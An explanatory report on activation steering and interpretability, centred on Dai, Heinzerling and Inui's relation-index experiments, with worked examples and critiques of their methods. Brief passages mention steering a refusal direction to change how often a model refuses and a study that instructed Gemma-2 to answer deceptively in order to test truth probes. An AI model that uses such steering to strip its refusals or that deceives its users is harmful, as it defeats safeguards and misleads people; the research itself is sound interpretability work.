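# Activation steering by relation index: how editing a subspace changes a language model's factual answers

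## How a model completes a fact and how its activations can be edited

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The text and the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Researchers use the technique to control models and to test ideas about how they work. The second use is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

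A prompt may tell a model that a table was made in Australia and designed in Japan, and then ask where the table was designed. To answer correctly, the model has to match each country to the right relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, reported that models do this with the help of a relation index, a number marking the order in which a text introduces each type of relation. When the researchers shifted that number inside the model, the score of the original answer fell and the score of another relation's answer rose.

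### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. To complete the prompt "The table was made in Australia and designed in Japan. The table was designed in", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model that follows the widely used Llama design. Gaperon has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

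A layer updates an activation only by adding to it:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream. The two added terms come from different kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's token. The head then adds a weighted sum of the information it extracts from these tokens to the current token's residual stream. Heads don't use later tokens, so the activation at "Japan" can carry information about "table" and "designed", which come before it, but not about the question that follows. Only the activation at the last token, here the final "in", can carry information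 about the whole prompt.

Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time. A first matrix compares the token's activation with many patterns, a nonlinear function determines how strongly each pattern counts, and a second matrix adds a vector for each pattern that matched. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compare this to looking up entries in a memory, with the patterns as keys and the added vectors as values.

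After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation of the final token into logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Japan" has a logit of 12 and "Australia" a logit of 10, "Japan" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4).

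The additive design makes editing practical. Ferrando and colleagues show that, apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum of contributions from the individual attention heads and MLP layers. A researcher can add a vector where those components add theirs, and every later layer then computes from the changed total.

### Stated facts and trained facts

In this report, a fact consists of an entity, a relation and an attribute. Dai and colleagues give the example (table, manufactured in, Australia). A model can get the attribute from two sources.

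A stated fact is one that the prompt supplies. Training cannot have taught the model where this particular table was made, so the model must retrieve "Australia" from earlier in the prompt. Experimenters often pair entities and attributes arbitrarily so that general knowledge doesn't help the model answer. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by "Box Z contains the". For other relations they filled sentence templates from a pool of 224 objects and 523 personal names.

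A trained fact is one that the model learned in training and can complete when the prompt doesn't supply the answer. For example, a model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", an attribute that has to come from its weights.

A model can copy an attribute from the prompt or recall it from training, even for the same triple. If a prompt opens with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and then asks for the city, the model might copy the answer, recall it or do some of both. Arbitrary pairings of subject and attribute remove this ambiguity because the model can't recall them from training.

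The main relation-index experiments test facts stated in the prompt. Dai and colleagues generated texts of several sentences in which each attribute belongs to exactly one entity-relation pair, and they asked the model only about what those texts said. An edit that changes the answer in this setting may redirect the model from one place in the prompt to another. The same edit might not change what the model recalls from its weights, because that recall may involve other components. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention primarily routes and combines information across tokens, while MLP layers often retrieve factual knowledge.

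### Directions, subspaces and projection

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept can correspond to a direction in this space, and that an activation's position along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

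A subspace is a small set of such directions taken together. Projecting an activation onto a subspace means computing its position along those directions and ignoring everything else.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that an activation is (2, 1) and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the activation lies 2 units along the direction. That part of the activation is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the direction. A researcher can change the 2 without changing the remainder. Changing either of the activation's original two numbers alone would change both parts, because each number mixes them.

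*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which this mixing misleads the investigator. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two internal numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. With inputs (0, 1), the internal numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and the total is −1.2. With inputs (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the total is 0.08.

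The first internal number does not stand for the first input. If it did, copying 0.60 from the second run into the first would have the same effect as making both inputs true, and the output would be "true". Instead, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the output remains "false". If the investigator first undoes the rotation, each axis matches one input exactly, and copying the value along the first axis produces "true".

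In a real model nobody knows the right directions in advance. Three methods of finding them recur in this field:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most.
- Partial least squares (PLS) finds the directions that best predict a label, such as an index number, which the researcher has attached to each activation.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains directions so that swapping values along them between two runs changes the output in the way a hypothesis predicts.

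PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, but it uses no labels, so those directions may have nothing to do with the concept under study. Barez and colleagues report that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels. PLS uses labels but not the model's output. DAS does use the output, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching carried out after a change of coordinates. In the experiments with stated facts, Dai and colleagues relied mainly on PCA in 2024, and the 2026 study of the relation index uses PLS. Because neither method uses the model's output, the researchers still had to test whether the directions they had found affect the answer.

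### Reading, patching, steering and ablation

A researcher who has a direction can use it in four operations. The table applies each one to the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the example above. The patching example also uses a hypothetical second run with the activation (5, 0), which lies 3 units along the same direction.

| Operation | What happens to (2, 1) | Question it can answer |
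|---|---|---|
| Reading with a probe | It stays (2, 1), and the probe returns 2 | Can an observer recover the information from this activation? |
| Patching along the direction | The 2 becomes 3, which gives (2.6, 1.8) | Is this part of the activation enough to bring over the other run's answer? |
| Steering by 1.5 units | The 2 becomes 3.5, which gives (2.9, 2.2) | Does a push this way move the output as predicted? |
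| Ablation | The 2 becomes 0, which gives (0.8, −0.6) | Does the output depend on what lies along this direction? |

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a language model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activation by a set of weights and adds a constant. The researcher fits those weights on labelled examples, without changing the language model, and then checks the predictions on new examples.

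Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run the table prompt with the ending "The table was made in" and save the last token's activation at some layer. The researcher then runs the prompt with an ending about where the table was designed, and overwrites the activation at the same layer and token with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Japan" towards "Australia", the saved activation carried information that selects between the two. Researchers usually measure the change in the two candidates' logits. Replacing the whole activation copies everything in it that differs between the runs, so patching only the part within a subspace tests the narrower claim that this subspace carries the relevant information.

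Steering adds a vector and needs no second run at the moment of the edit. In the common construction the researcher averages the activations for two groups of prompts and takes the difference:

edited activation = activation + α × (average of group A − average of group B)

The factor α sets the strength. In an example about refusal that Barez and colleagues discuss, group A contains requests that a model refuses, and group B contains matched requests that it should comply with. Moving activations along the difference can strongly change how often the model refuses. This is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, though Barez and colleagues caution that it does not by itself explain the mechanism.

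Ablation removes information by setting a component's output to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts or, as in the table, subtracting the part that lies along a direction. If the model then performs worse, the removed part contributed to its performance. If the answer does not change, the removed part may still normally play a role, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Patching and ablation test different things, so a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

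### Why decoding does not show use

An accurate probe does not necessarily show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than they seem. There are several ways to misinterpret such a result.

The probe may have detected something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe appears to recover a word's grammatical category, but the activations may only record which word it is. Similarly, a probe for an index that counts things in the order they appear in a text may be detecting their position, since order correlates with position. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Finally, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn part of the task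 itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on random labels.

Even when a probe passes this comparison, the result shows only that an observer can extract the signal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes this from steerability. For example, a probe might recover the height of a red mug from the activations. Testing steerability requires editing the activations to encode a greater height and checking whether the robot reaches for a mug at that height.

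In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between features that align with a linear probe for truth and features that a model's answers are sensitive to. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into 16,384 candidate features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

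They then ablated features in groups of equal size. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only features moved the probe's own reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The main experiment also covers only one model and one probe. Still, it is a clear case of features mattering much less to the answer than to the probe.

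In their 2024 work on stated facts, Dai and colleagues found a direction along which entities line up in the order they appear in the text. They noted that the model might encode this order without using it to choose an answer, so they moved the activation of "Z" in the question about Box Z step by step along the direction. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" and then to "map", the contents of the next two boxes.

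## What a relation index is and how it is found

A relation index is a number given to each type of relation in a text, following the order in which the text introduces them. If a text first gives the place where a table was made and then the place where it was designed, "manufactured in" has relation index 1 and "designed in" has relation index 2. Each type of relation has the same index for every entity in the text. The same index can refer to a different relation in another text. If that text introduces the place of design first, "designed in" has index 1 there.

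An entity index numbers the entities in the same way. Suppose the text says the table was made in Australia and designed in Japan, then says a brush was made in China and designed in France. The table is entity 1 and the brush is entity 2. Each fact also has an order of mention, its place in the list of all the facts.

| Attribute | Entity index | Relation index | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
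| Australia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the second sentence gave the place of design first, "France" would belong to the third fact instead of the fourth, but its entity index and relation index would both still be 2.

Dai and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model encodes both indices in the activation of the attribute's token. Their proposal builds on two earlier ideas, the binding ID and the ordering ID, which give each entity-attribute pair only one number.

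### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies prompts about two people and two countries. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model tags each pair with a binding ID. The activation at "Bob" contains the name and a tag, and the activation at "Thailand" contains the country and the matching tag. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches his. They also proposed that the tag is a vector which the model simply adds:

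activation at the attribute = vector for the attribute + vector for tag k

The same holds for entities, which have their own vector for each tag.

To test this, the researchers averaged the activations of the first and second attributes separately over 500 samples and took the difference between the two averages. The countries varied at random, so their contributions should cancel and leave the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second should swap the tags, and the model should give each person the other's city.

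The results matched the prediction. Swapping the attributes' tags reduced LLaMA-30b's accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less, and swapping the entities' tags reduced it to 1% or less. Swapping both sets made the tags match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a tag simply records the token's position in the prompt. They edited the information about token positions so that the two entities, or the two attributes, appeared to trade places, and the model's answers hardly changed.

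Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the tags in prompts with three pairs with tags from a different task. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 87% with tags from a task that lists all the entities before any of the attributes, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Chance was about 33%. The tags therefore carry over to quite different texts, though they also found a question-answering task in which the model uses another mechanism.

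Mixtures of tag vectors also worked as tags, but the model confused two pairs if their tags were close together. The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous region of the activation space in which distance matters.

### Ordering IDs

In 2024, Dai and colleagues traced these tags to a simpler quantity, the order in which items appear in the text. They defined the ordering ID of an entity or attribute as its place in the order of input, starting from 0. In a list of boxes and their contents, the first box and the first object both have ordering ID 0, so ordering IDs pair them in the same way as binding IDs. But two items can share an ordering ID without being bound. In "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around", both items have ordering ID 0, but the coffee isn't in the box, so the model has nothing to bind.

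Each prompt in the main experiment listed seven boxes and their contents, followed by a question about what one box contained. The researchers collected the activations of that box's letter in the question across 1,000 prompts and applied PCA to them. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, including layer 8, the ordering ID increased along one principal component.

They then edited the letter of the first box at layer 8:

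edited activation = activation + α × (position in the subspace + number of steps × v)

The part in brackets is a position in the subspace. The researchers converted this position back into the coordinates of the full activation. With α = 3.0 and v = 2.5, each additional step moved the activation 7.5 units along the component.

In the prompt about Box Z, the seven boxes held coffee, stone, a map, a coat, string, a watch and meat, in that order. One step gave "stone", two and three steps both gave "map", four gave "string", five "watch" and six "meat", so the coat never appeared. Dai and colleagues explain this by noting that each ordering ID covers a range along the component, so two successive steps can end in the same range and one step can jump over a range. Across all the prompts, three steps most often produced the content of the fourth box, as this explanation predicts.

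Oddly, the formula adds a multiple of the activation's original position whatever the number of steps. A second version of the edit left out this term and added the difference between the average positions of two ordering IDs. It produced similar changes in the answers.

Two controls tested whether the component records token position. In the first, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the prompt, which moves every later token without changing the order of the boxes. The value along the component correlated strongly with the ordering ID and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In the second, they inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first box. If one step only shifted the encoded position by a fixed number of tokens, the new position would be that of an "ah", and the answer should not become "stone". But the edit worked much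 as before.

The ordering ID does not explain how a model tells relations apart. Each dataset used a single relation, such as "is in" or "is sold by", and Dai and colleagues noted that they had not analysed the relation's effect. Even for a single relation, order is only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined nine models and ten binding tasks, and found that retrieval by position works well for entities near the beginning or end of a prompt but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms give the model a sharper signal.

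### Texts with several relations

Work on reading facts out of a model had already used texts with more than one relation. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They wanted to recover statements such as "Carol lives in Italy" from the activations of Tulu-2-13b.

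Their method works in three steps:

- Probes identify the tokens that stand for names, countries, occupations and foods.
- A similarity score, which the researchers compute within a binding subspace, measures how strongly each attribute belongs to each name.
- The method pairs each attribute with the name that has the highest score.

The method never has to identify the relation directly, because the kind of attribute is enough to infer it. In these texts, a country is always where somebody lives and an occupation is always somebody's job. The probes learned from simple template sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where they scored within 10% of what Feng and colleagues obtained by prompting the model.

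The shortcut doesn't work for the table and the brush. "Australia" and "Japan" are both countries and both belong to the table, so neither the kind of attribute nor the entity distinguishes them. The model needs some other information about the relation, and in 2026 Dai and colleagues proposed that the relation index provides it.

An indexed triple represents a fact with numbers in place of the entity and the relation. For example, (Brush, designed in, France) becomes (2, 2, France). The pair (2, 2) is a cell, and each cell holds one attribute. On this account, a model answers where the brush was designed by combining entity index 2 with relation index 2 and retrieving the attribute from that cell.

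### The dataset

To look for the indices, Dai and colleagues needed texts in which they knew the cell of every attribute. They generated 1,000 short narratives in each of five domains: countries, cities, jobs, objects and personal relationships. Every narrative has three entities and four relations, and therefore twelve attributes. In the country domain, the entities are products and the relations are "manufactured in", "designed in", "exported to" and "banned in".

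The researchers drew the entities and attributes from lists of single-token words, with 51 objects and 23 countries for this domain. They arranged the words in a table and turned the table into template sentences, which GPT-4o-mini rewrote as a story. In one story, a boot on sale in a busy market was made in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India. The same story then describes a radio and a chair.

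The researchers sampled the countries, so the name "Mexico" alone doesn't indicate which cell it belongs to. The relations are less well controlled, because in the published examples the relations of each domain always come in the same order. Index 2 in the country domain, for example, always means "designed in". A method that recovers the 2 may therefore have detected either the relation "designed in" or the second place in a product's list of facts. Dai and colleagues ran separate tests with reordered facts and with relations of similar meaning to find out what the index represents.

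### Fitting a projection to the indices

The researchers took the activation of each attribute token at layer 15 and labelled it with its entity index and relation index. One domain has 12,000 such tokens. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers in both models studied, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

PLS then predicts the two indices from an activation's position along the directions it finds, which are called components. The researchers choose how many components to use. For "France" in the example, a good prediction is close to (2, 2).

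They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if all predictions are exact and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average index. For a relation index that takes the values 1 to 4 equally often, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about a quarter of a step.

For both models, a few components gave an almost perfect fit, and scores levelled off at about 2 to 5 components. The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20, with layer 15 at or near the peak, and weaker in the early and late layers. When the researchers plotted the activations along the first two components, the points formed a rough grid, with entities separated in one direction and relations in the other.

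The near-perfect fit for both indices rules out one simple alternative, that the model only counts the facts from 1 to 12. With three entities and four relations in a fixed order, such a count would predict the entity index fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the relation index badly, with an R² of about 0.1, because the relation index starts again at 1 with every new entity.

### Different arrangements of facts

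Texts in which each of three entities has all four relations are unusually regular, so Dai and colleagues wrote 13 other patterns with some relations missing and generated 1,000 texts for each. In one pattern, the first entity has relations 1 and 2, the second has relations 1 and 3, and the third has relations 2 and 4. R² stayed near 0.95 across the patterns.

This figure is less informative for the simplest patterns. In the first three, every relation occurs only once, so the relation index alone identifies the attribute, and the entity index rises with it. One component is therefore enough for a high score, and that score is not evidence of a grid. Projections from these patterns also transferred poorly to the more complex ones. A projection from a complex pattern worked on the simple ones only when the researchers decoded the relation index by itself.

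In another variation, the story gave the countries where the three products, a window, a glass and a keyboard, were made before it gave the place where the window was designed. The fit remained high, so the indices do not depend on the facts about one entity being adjacent.

### Does the model encode numbers or an order?

The model need not represent the indices as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dai and colleagues replaced them with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100, and fitted PLS again. PLS also predicted these labels, though slightly less well than the originals. They concluded that the activations preserve the order of the indices but not their exact values.

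The conclusion is plausible, but the test does not establish it. A model could store each relation along a separate direction, in no order, and a linear method with enough components could still assign 1, 3, 9 and 27 to the four relations, or equally well 9, 1, 27 and 3. The test used only increasing sequences, so it cannot distinguish an ordered code from an unordered one. The plots are better evidence of order, because neighbouring indices lie next to each other in the grid.

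### Comparison with propositional probes

Dai and colleagues also compared their projection with Feng and colleagues' method, using texts in which a stereotype can mislead the model. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and the text then gives the gender of the person in each country. The genders follow the stereotype in the "pro" condition and go against it in the "anti" condition. The task is to find which person the word "female" describes.

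| Method | Accuracy, pro | Accuracy, anti |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Propositional probes | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Projection onto the indices | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All three methods used Tulu-2-13b. Dai and colleagues measured only the last row themselves, using 400 texts. They estimated the first two rows from bar plots because the earlier paper did not give exact numbers. The 0.02 difference in the pro condition is therefore too small to interpret, though the 0.11 difference in the anti condition is more substantial.

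In this test, the projection predicted only the entity index (1 for the nurse and 2 for the CEO), so the result does not test the relation index. It suggests that the entity index is a good way to read which entity an attribute belongs to, even when the model's answer follows the stereotype.

### Transfer between domains

All the projections so far were tested on texts from the domain they came from, or from a variation of it. If models used one set of directions for the indices for every domain, a projection from the city domain should also work on jobs. Dai and colleagues applied each domain's projection to the other domains and got uneven scores, so they judged a single shared projection unlikely.

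They then shifted the activations before projecting them. To apply the city projection to the job domain, for example, they computed a translation vector for each cell:

translation for a cell = average city activation in that cell − average job activation in that cell

Adding these vectors to the job activations improved the scores. Dai and colleagues propose that the two domains share the part of the activation that encodes the index. The subject matter adds another part, which the projection cannot fully separate from the index, and adding the vectors corrects for the difference between the two subjects.

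The problem with this evidence is that every cell has its own translation vector. Suppose the city projection gave a relation index of 0.7 for every job activation, and so recovered nothing about the relation. The average city activations give values close to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the four translations would add about 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3, bringing the corrected values to about 1, 2, 3 and 4. The score would be excellent, but all of the information about the relation would have come from the translations.

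Dai and colleagues recognised that the translation vectors might contain index information. When they decoded these vectors alone, some gave better predictions than the original activations, and others, including those from jobs to cities, gave worse ones. Random vectors performed worse than the translations, but they contain no index information, so this control cannot show whether the translations do. A better test would use a single translation for each pair of domains, because a vector that is the same for all twelve cells cannot contain information about which cell an attribute belongs to.

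### Transfer to real text

The last decoding test used Re-DocRED, a dataset of real documents in which annotators have marked the relations. Dai and colleagues numbered the relations in the order their triples appear. In a biography of the American politician Bill Cole, his date of birth has relation index 1, his nationality 2, his party 3 and the West Virginia Senate 4. The researchers fitted a projection on the training documents and tested it on other documents, which they divided into three groups of 50 by similarity to the training documents.

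R² was higher for documents that resembled the training set. Dai and colleagues conclude that the signal is present in real text when the context is similar enough. But similar documents may also present their facts in a similar order. Short biographies often begin with a date of birth and a nationality, and a projection could learn those two relations without detecting any general index. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not determine how far the scheme extends to ordinary human writing.

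## Steering the relation index, step by step

An index that researchers can decode from an activation may still not affect the model's answer. To test whether the relation index does, Dai and colleagues edited activations while Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answered questions about the stories. They first needed a type of question that a model could not answer just by matching words.

### A question that leaves out the relation

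Dai and colleagues avoided direct questions because a model could answer them by copying from the story, without using any representation of the relation. In one story, Sean hails from Phoenix and currently resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. A direct question would end with "Jose is now living in", and the story has almost the same words just before "Berlin". Many models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

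The researchers asked the model, "Based on the context, given like Sean to Perm, Jose to". The pair "Sean to Perm" is an exemplar, meaning an example of the relation. To answer "Berlin", the model has to work out from the story that Sean lives in Perm, then find the city where Jose lives. The researchers call this a one-shot query because it contains one example.

No word in the question names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the exemplar. This gives researchers a specific token to edit. However, all the interventions in the study use one-shot queries, so they don't show how much the relation index contributes when a question names the relation and word matching is possible.

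Dai and colleagues propose that the model answers a one-shot query as follows:

1. From "Perm", the model extracts relation index 2.
2. From "Jose", it extracts entity index 2. The researchers describe these two operations as parallel.
3. At the last token, "to", the two indices together define a position in the subspace, in cell (2, 2).
4. The model finds the attribute in the story whose indices match this position, and answers "Berlin".

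"Perm" also has an entity index, which is 1 because the city belongs to Sean. That index has no role in the proposed mechanism.

### The formula

To change an index from j to j + 1, the researchers first calculate the average step between the two:

s = average of (W × activation with index j + 1 − W × activation with index j)

They then add this step to the activation they want to edit:

edited activation = activation + α × Wᵀ × s

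W is the projection matrix that PLS produces. It converts the 4,096 numbers of an activation into five that give its position in the subspace, so the step s also has five numbers. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, converts the step back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The factor α sets the strength of the edit. The researchers fitted W on the type of token they were going to edit, so the matrix for entities in the question differs from the one for attributes.

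This is a version of the usual steering vector. Because W is linear, s equals W times the difference between the average activations for the two indices. Passing that difference through W and Wᵀ limits the edit to the directions PLS found.

To see what α does, suppose the subspace has only two coordinates, the entity index and the relation index, and the exemplar's attribute is at (1, 1). Suppose also that the average step s is (0.05, 0.95), which is almost one unit of relation index with a slight drift in the entity index. The edit moves the attribute to (1 + 0.05α, 1 + 0.95α). If the boundary between two cells is halfway between their centres, the attribute crosses into the next cell when 0.95α exceeds 0.5, so α must be above about 0.53.

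| α | New position | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (1.02, 1.38) | (1, 1) |
| 1.0 | (1.05, 1.95) | (1, 2) |
| 1.6 | (1.08, 2.52) | (1, 3) |

Dai and colleagues searched for α between 0.4 and 1.6. In this simplified case, the lower limit is too weak to change the cell and the upper limit overshoots by one cell, so the result depends heavily on the choice of α.

The calculation also assumes that the rows of W are orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. In general, the position after the edit is:

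W × edited activation = W × activation + α × W Wᵀ × s

The actual shift is therefore α × W Wᵀ × s, which equals α × s if the rows of W are orthonormal, but PLS doesn't guarantee that. Suppose W Wᵀ has ones on its diagonal and 0.4 off it. Each unit of α then moves the attribute by (0.43, 0.97) instead of (0.05, 0.95). With an α of 1.3, the attribute ends up at (1.56, 2.26), in cell (2, 2), so an edit meant for the relation index has also changed the entity index. Adjusting α can correct for rows that are too long or too short, but not for rows that aren't perpendicular. Under the proposed mechanism, this error would matter at the last token, where the model uses both indices, but not at the exemplar, whose entity index the model doesn't use.

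The researchers took activations from layers 10 to 20, but they also do not specify whether they edited these layers one at a time or all eleven together. A vector added to the residual stream remains there unless later layers remove it. Adding 0.4 of a step (α = 0.4) at each of the eleven layers could therefore shift the activations by up to 4.4 steps in total.

They selected α by beam search, which usually builds a sequence of choices while keeping several of the best candidates at each stage. So α may have differed between layers, but they do not report the chosen values or the selection criterion. If they selected α on the same questions they used to measure the effect, the published effect is probably larger than it would be on new questions.

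### From "China" to "France"

Dai and colleagues illustrate the intervention with a story about a table and a brush. The table was manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico. The brush was designed in France and crafted in China. The question is "given like table to Australia, brush to". Part of the story appears in a short March 2026 version of the study.

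Without an edit, the expected process is:

- "Australia" supplies relation index 1, for the place of manufacture.
- "brush" supplies entity index 2.
- Cell (2, 1) contains "China", which is the correct answer.

The researchers then shift "Australia" from relation index 1 to 2. They edit the word's activations where it appears in the question and leave its earlier occurrence in the story unchanged. The entity index still comes from "brush", so the model should now retrieve the attribute in cell (2, 2), which is "France". That would also be the correct answer if the exemplar were "table to Italy", so the edit in effect changes which relation the exemplar illustrates while leaving its text the same.

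The story gives the brush's place of design before its place of manufacture, the reverse of the order for the table. "France" is therefore the first fact about the brush, but it has relation index 2 because the text introduced "designed in" second when it described the table. An edit that selected the second fact about the brush would leave the answer as "China", so the example distinguishes relation index from the order of facts about the brush. However, the example comes from a diagram of the method, and the researchers do not give the logits for this prompt. Their experiments with reordered facts test whether the index follows the relation.

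### Three places to intervene

Dai and colleagues steered each of the three question tokens involved in the proposed mechanism. In the example story, the boot was made in Mexico, the radio was made in Japan and designed in Brazil, and the chair was made in Sweden. For the question "given like boot to Mexico, radio to", the correct answer is "Japan", in cell (2, 1).

| Edited token | Intended change | Expected answer |
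|---|---|---|
| "Mexico", the exemplar's attribute | Relation index 1 to 2 | Brazil |
| "radio", the entity in the question | Entity index 2 to 3 | Sweden |
| The final "to" | Relation index 1 to 2 | Brazil |
| The final "to" | Entity index 2 to 3 | Sweden |

The researchers compared the logits of the original and expected answers before and after each edit. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, steering the relation index at the exemplar lowered the original answer's logit and raised the expected answer's in all five domains. Steering the entity index at the entity in the question had the same effect, as did steering either index at the last token. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern at all three places, according to the appendix text, although the caption of one Qwen chart names the Llama model, apparently by mistake. Both models also showed this pattern when the researchers replaced the stories with plain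 tables or template sentences.

The agreement between the three places is the best evidence for the mechanism as a whole. If the model combined the indices in a very different way, we would have little reason to expect edits at "Mexico" and at the final "to" to favour the same answer. Dai and colleagues do not report one informative test, which is to shift the entity index of "Mexico". This edit should have no effect, because on this account the model takes the entity index from "radio".

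They also report logits but not the percentage of answers that changed. Logits can move in the intended direction while the answer stays the same. Suppose "Japan" has a logit of 12 and "Brazil" a logit of 8, and steering changes them to 11 and 9. "Japan" goes from about 55 times as probable as "Brazil" to about 7 times. This would count as successful suppression and promotion, but the model would still answer "Japan". Dai and colleagues, by contrast, showed answers that did change in their 2024 work on boxes.

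The scale of the scores is also unclear. In the March version of the steering chart, the "logit score" axis runs from 0 to 0.8. Raw logits for a likely next token are usually much higher, so the scores may be probabilities or rescaled logits. If they are probabilities, an edit that merely disrupted retrieval and made "Japan" less likely could make "Brazil" more likely without changing the index, because probabilities sum to one. Each story contains twelve attributes, but the charts show only the original answer and the expected one. Scores for the other ten would show whether the expected answer gains more than the rest.

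Steering along random directions would also help check this, but Dai and colleagues ran their main random control on a different intervention, the perturbation test. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) includes a random-direction control for another edit, which adds an "ordinal vector" to the model's state. This vector is the average change in the state when the question switches from a fact mentioned at one position in the order to a fact mentioned at another. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding it produced the complete intended answer in 84.1% of cases, while random vectors of equal length did so in at most 0.01%. Replacing the state with the model's own state for the target question, which Zhou used as the ceiling, succeeded in 96.9% of cases. No comparable figures exist for the relation index, so we can't say which edit works better.

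### A map of the logits

The steering tests change tokens in the question, but in another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the attributes in the story. If the model finds "Berlin" by its position in the subspace, moving it to a different position should make it harder to retrieve.

They sampled 10,000 points from the area that the activations cover along the first two PLS directions. They then took the attributes from 50 stories and moved each one in relation to the sampled points:

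edited activation = activation + α × Wᵀ × (sampled point − W × activation)

After each edit, they asked the question whose answer is that attribute and recorded the attribute's logit. For "Berlin", they edited the word in the story, asked "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", and measured the logit of "Berlin".

The resulting map is a rough grid of regions, one for each pair of indices. Within a region, the attribute with those indices has the highest logit, and that logit declines smoothly with distance from the region's centre. Maps for the other domains and for Qwen3-8B have the same general structure.

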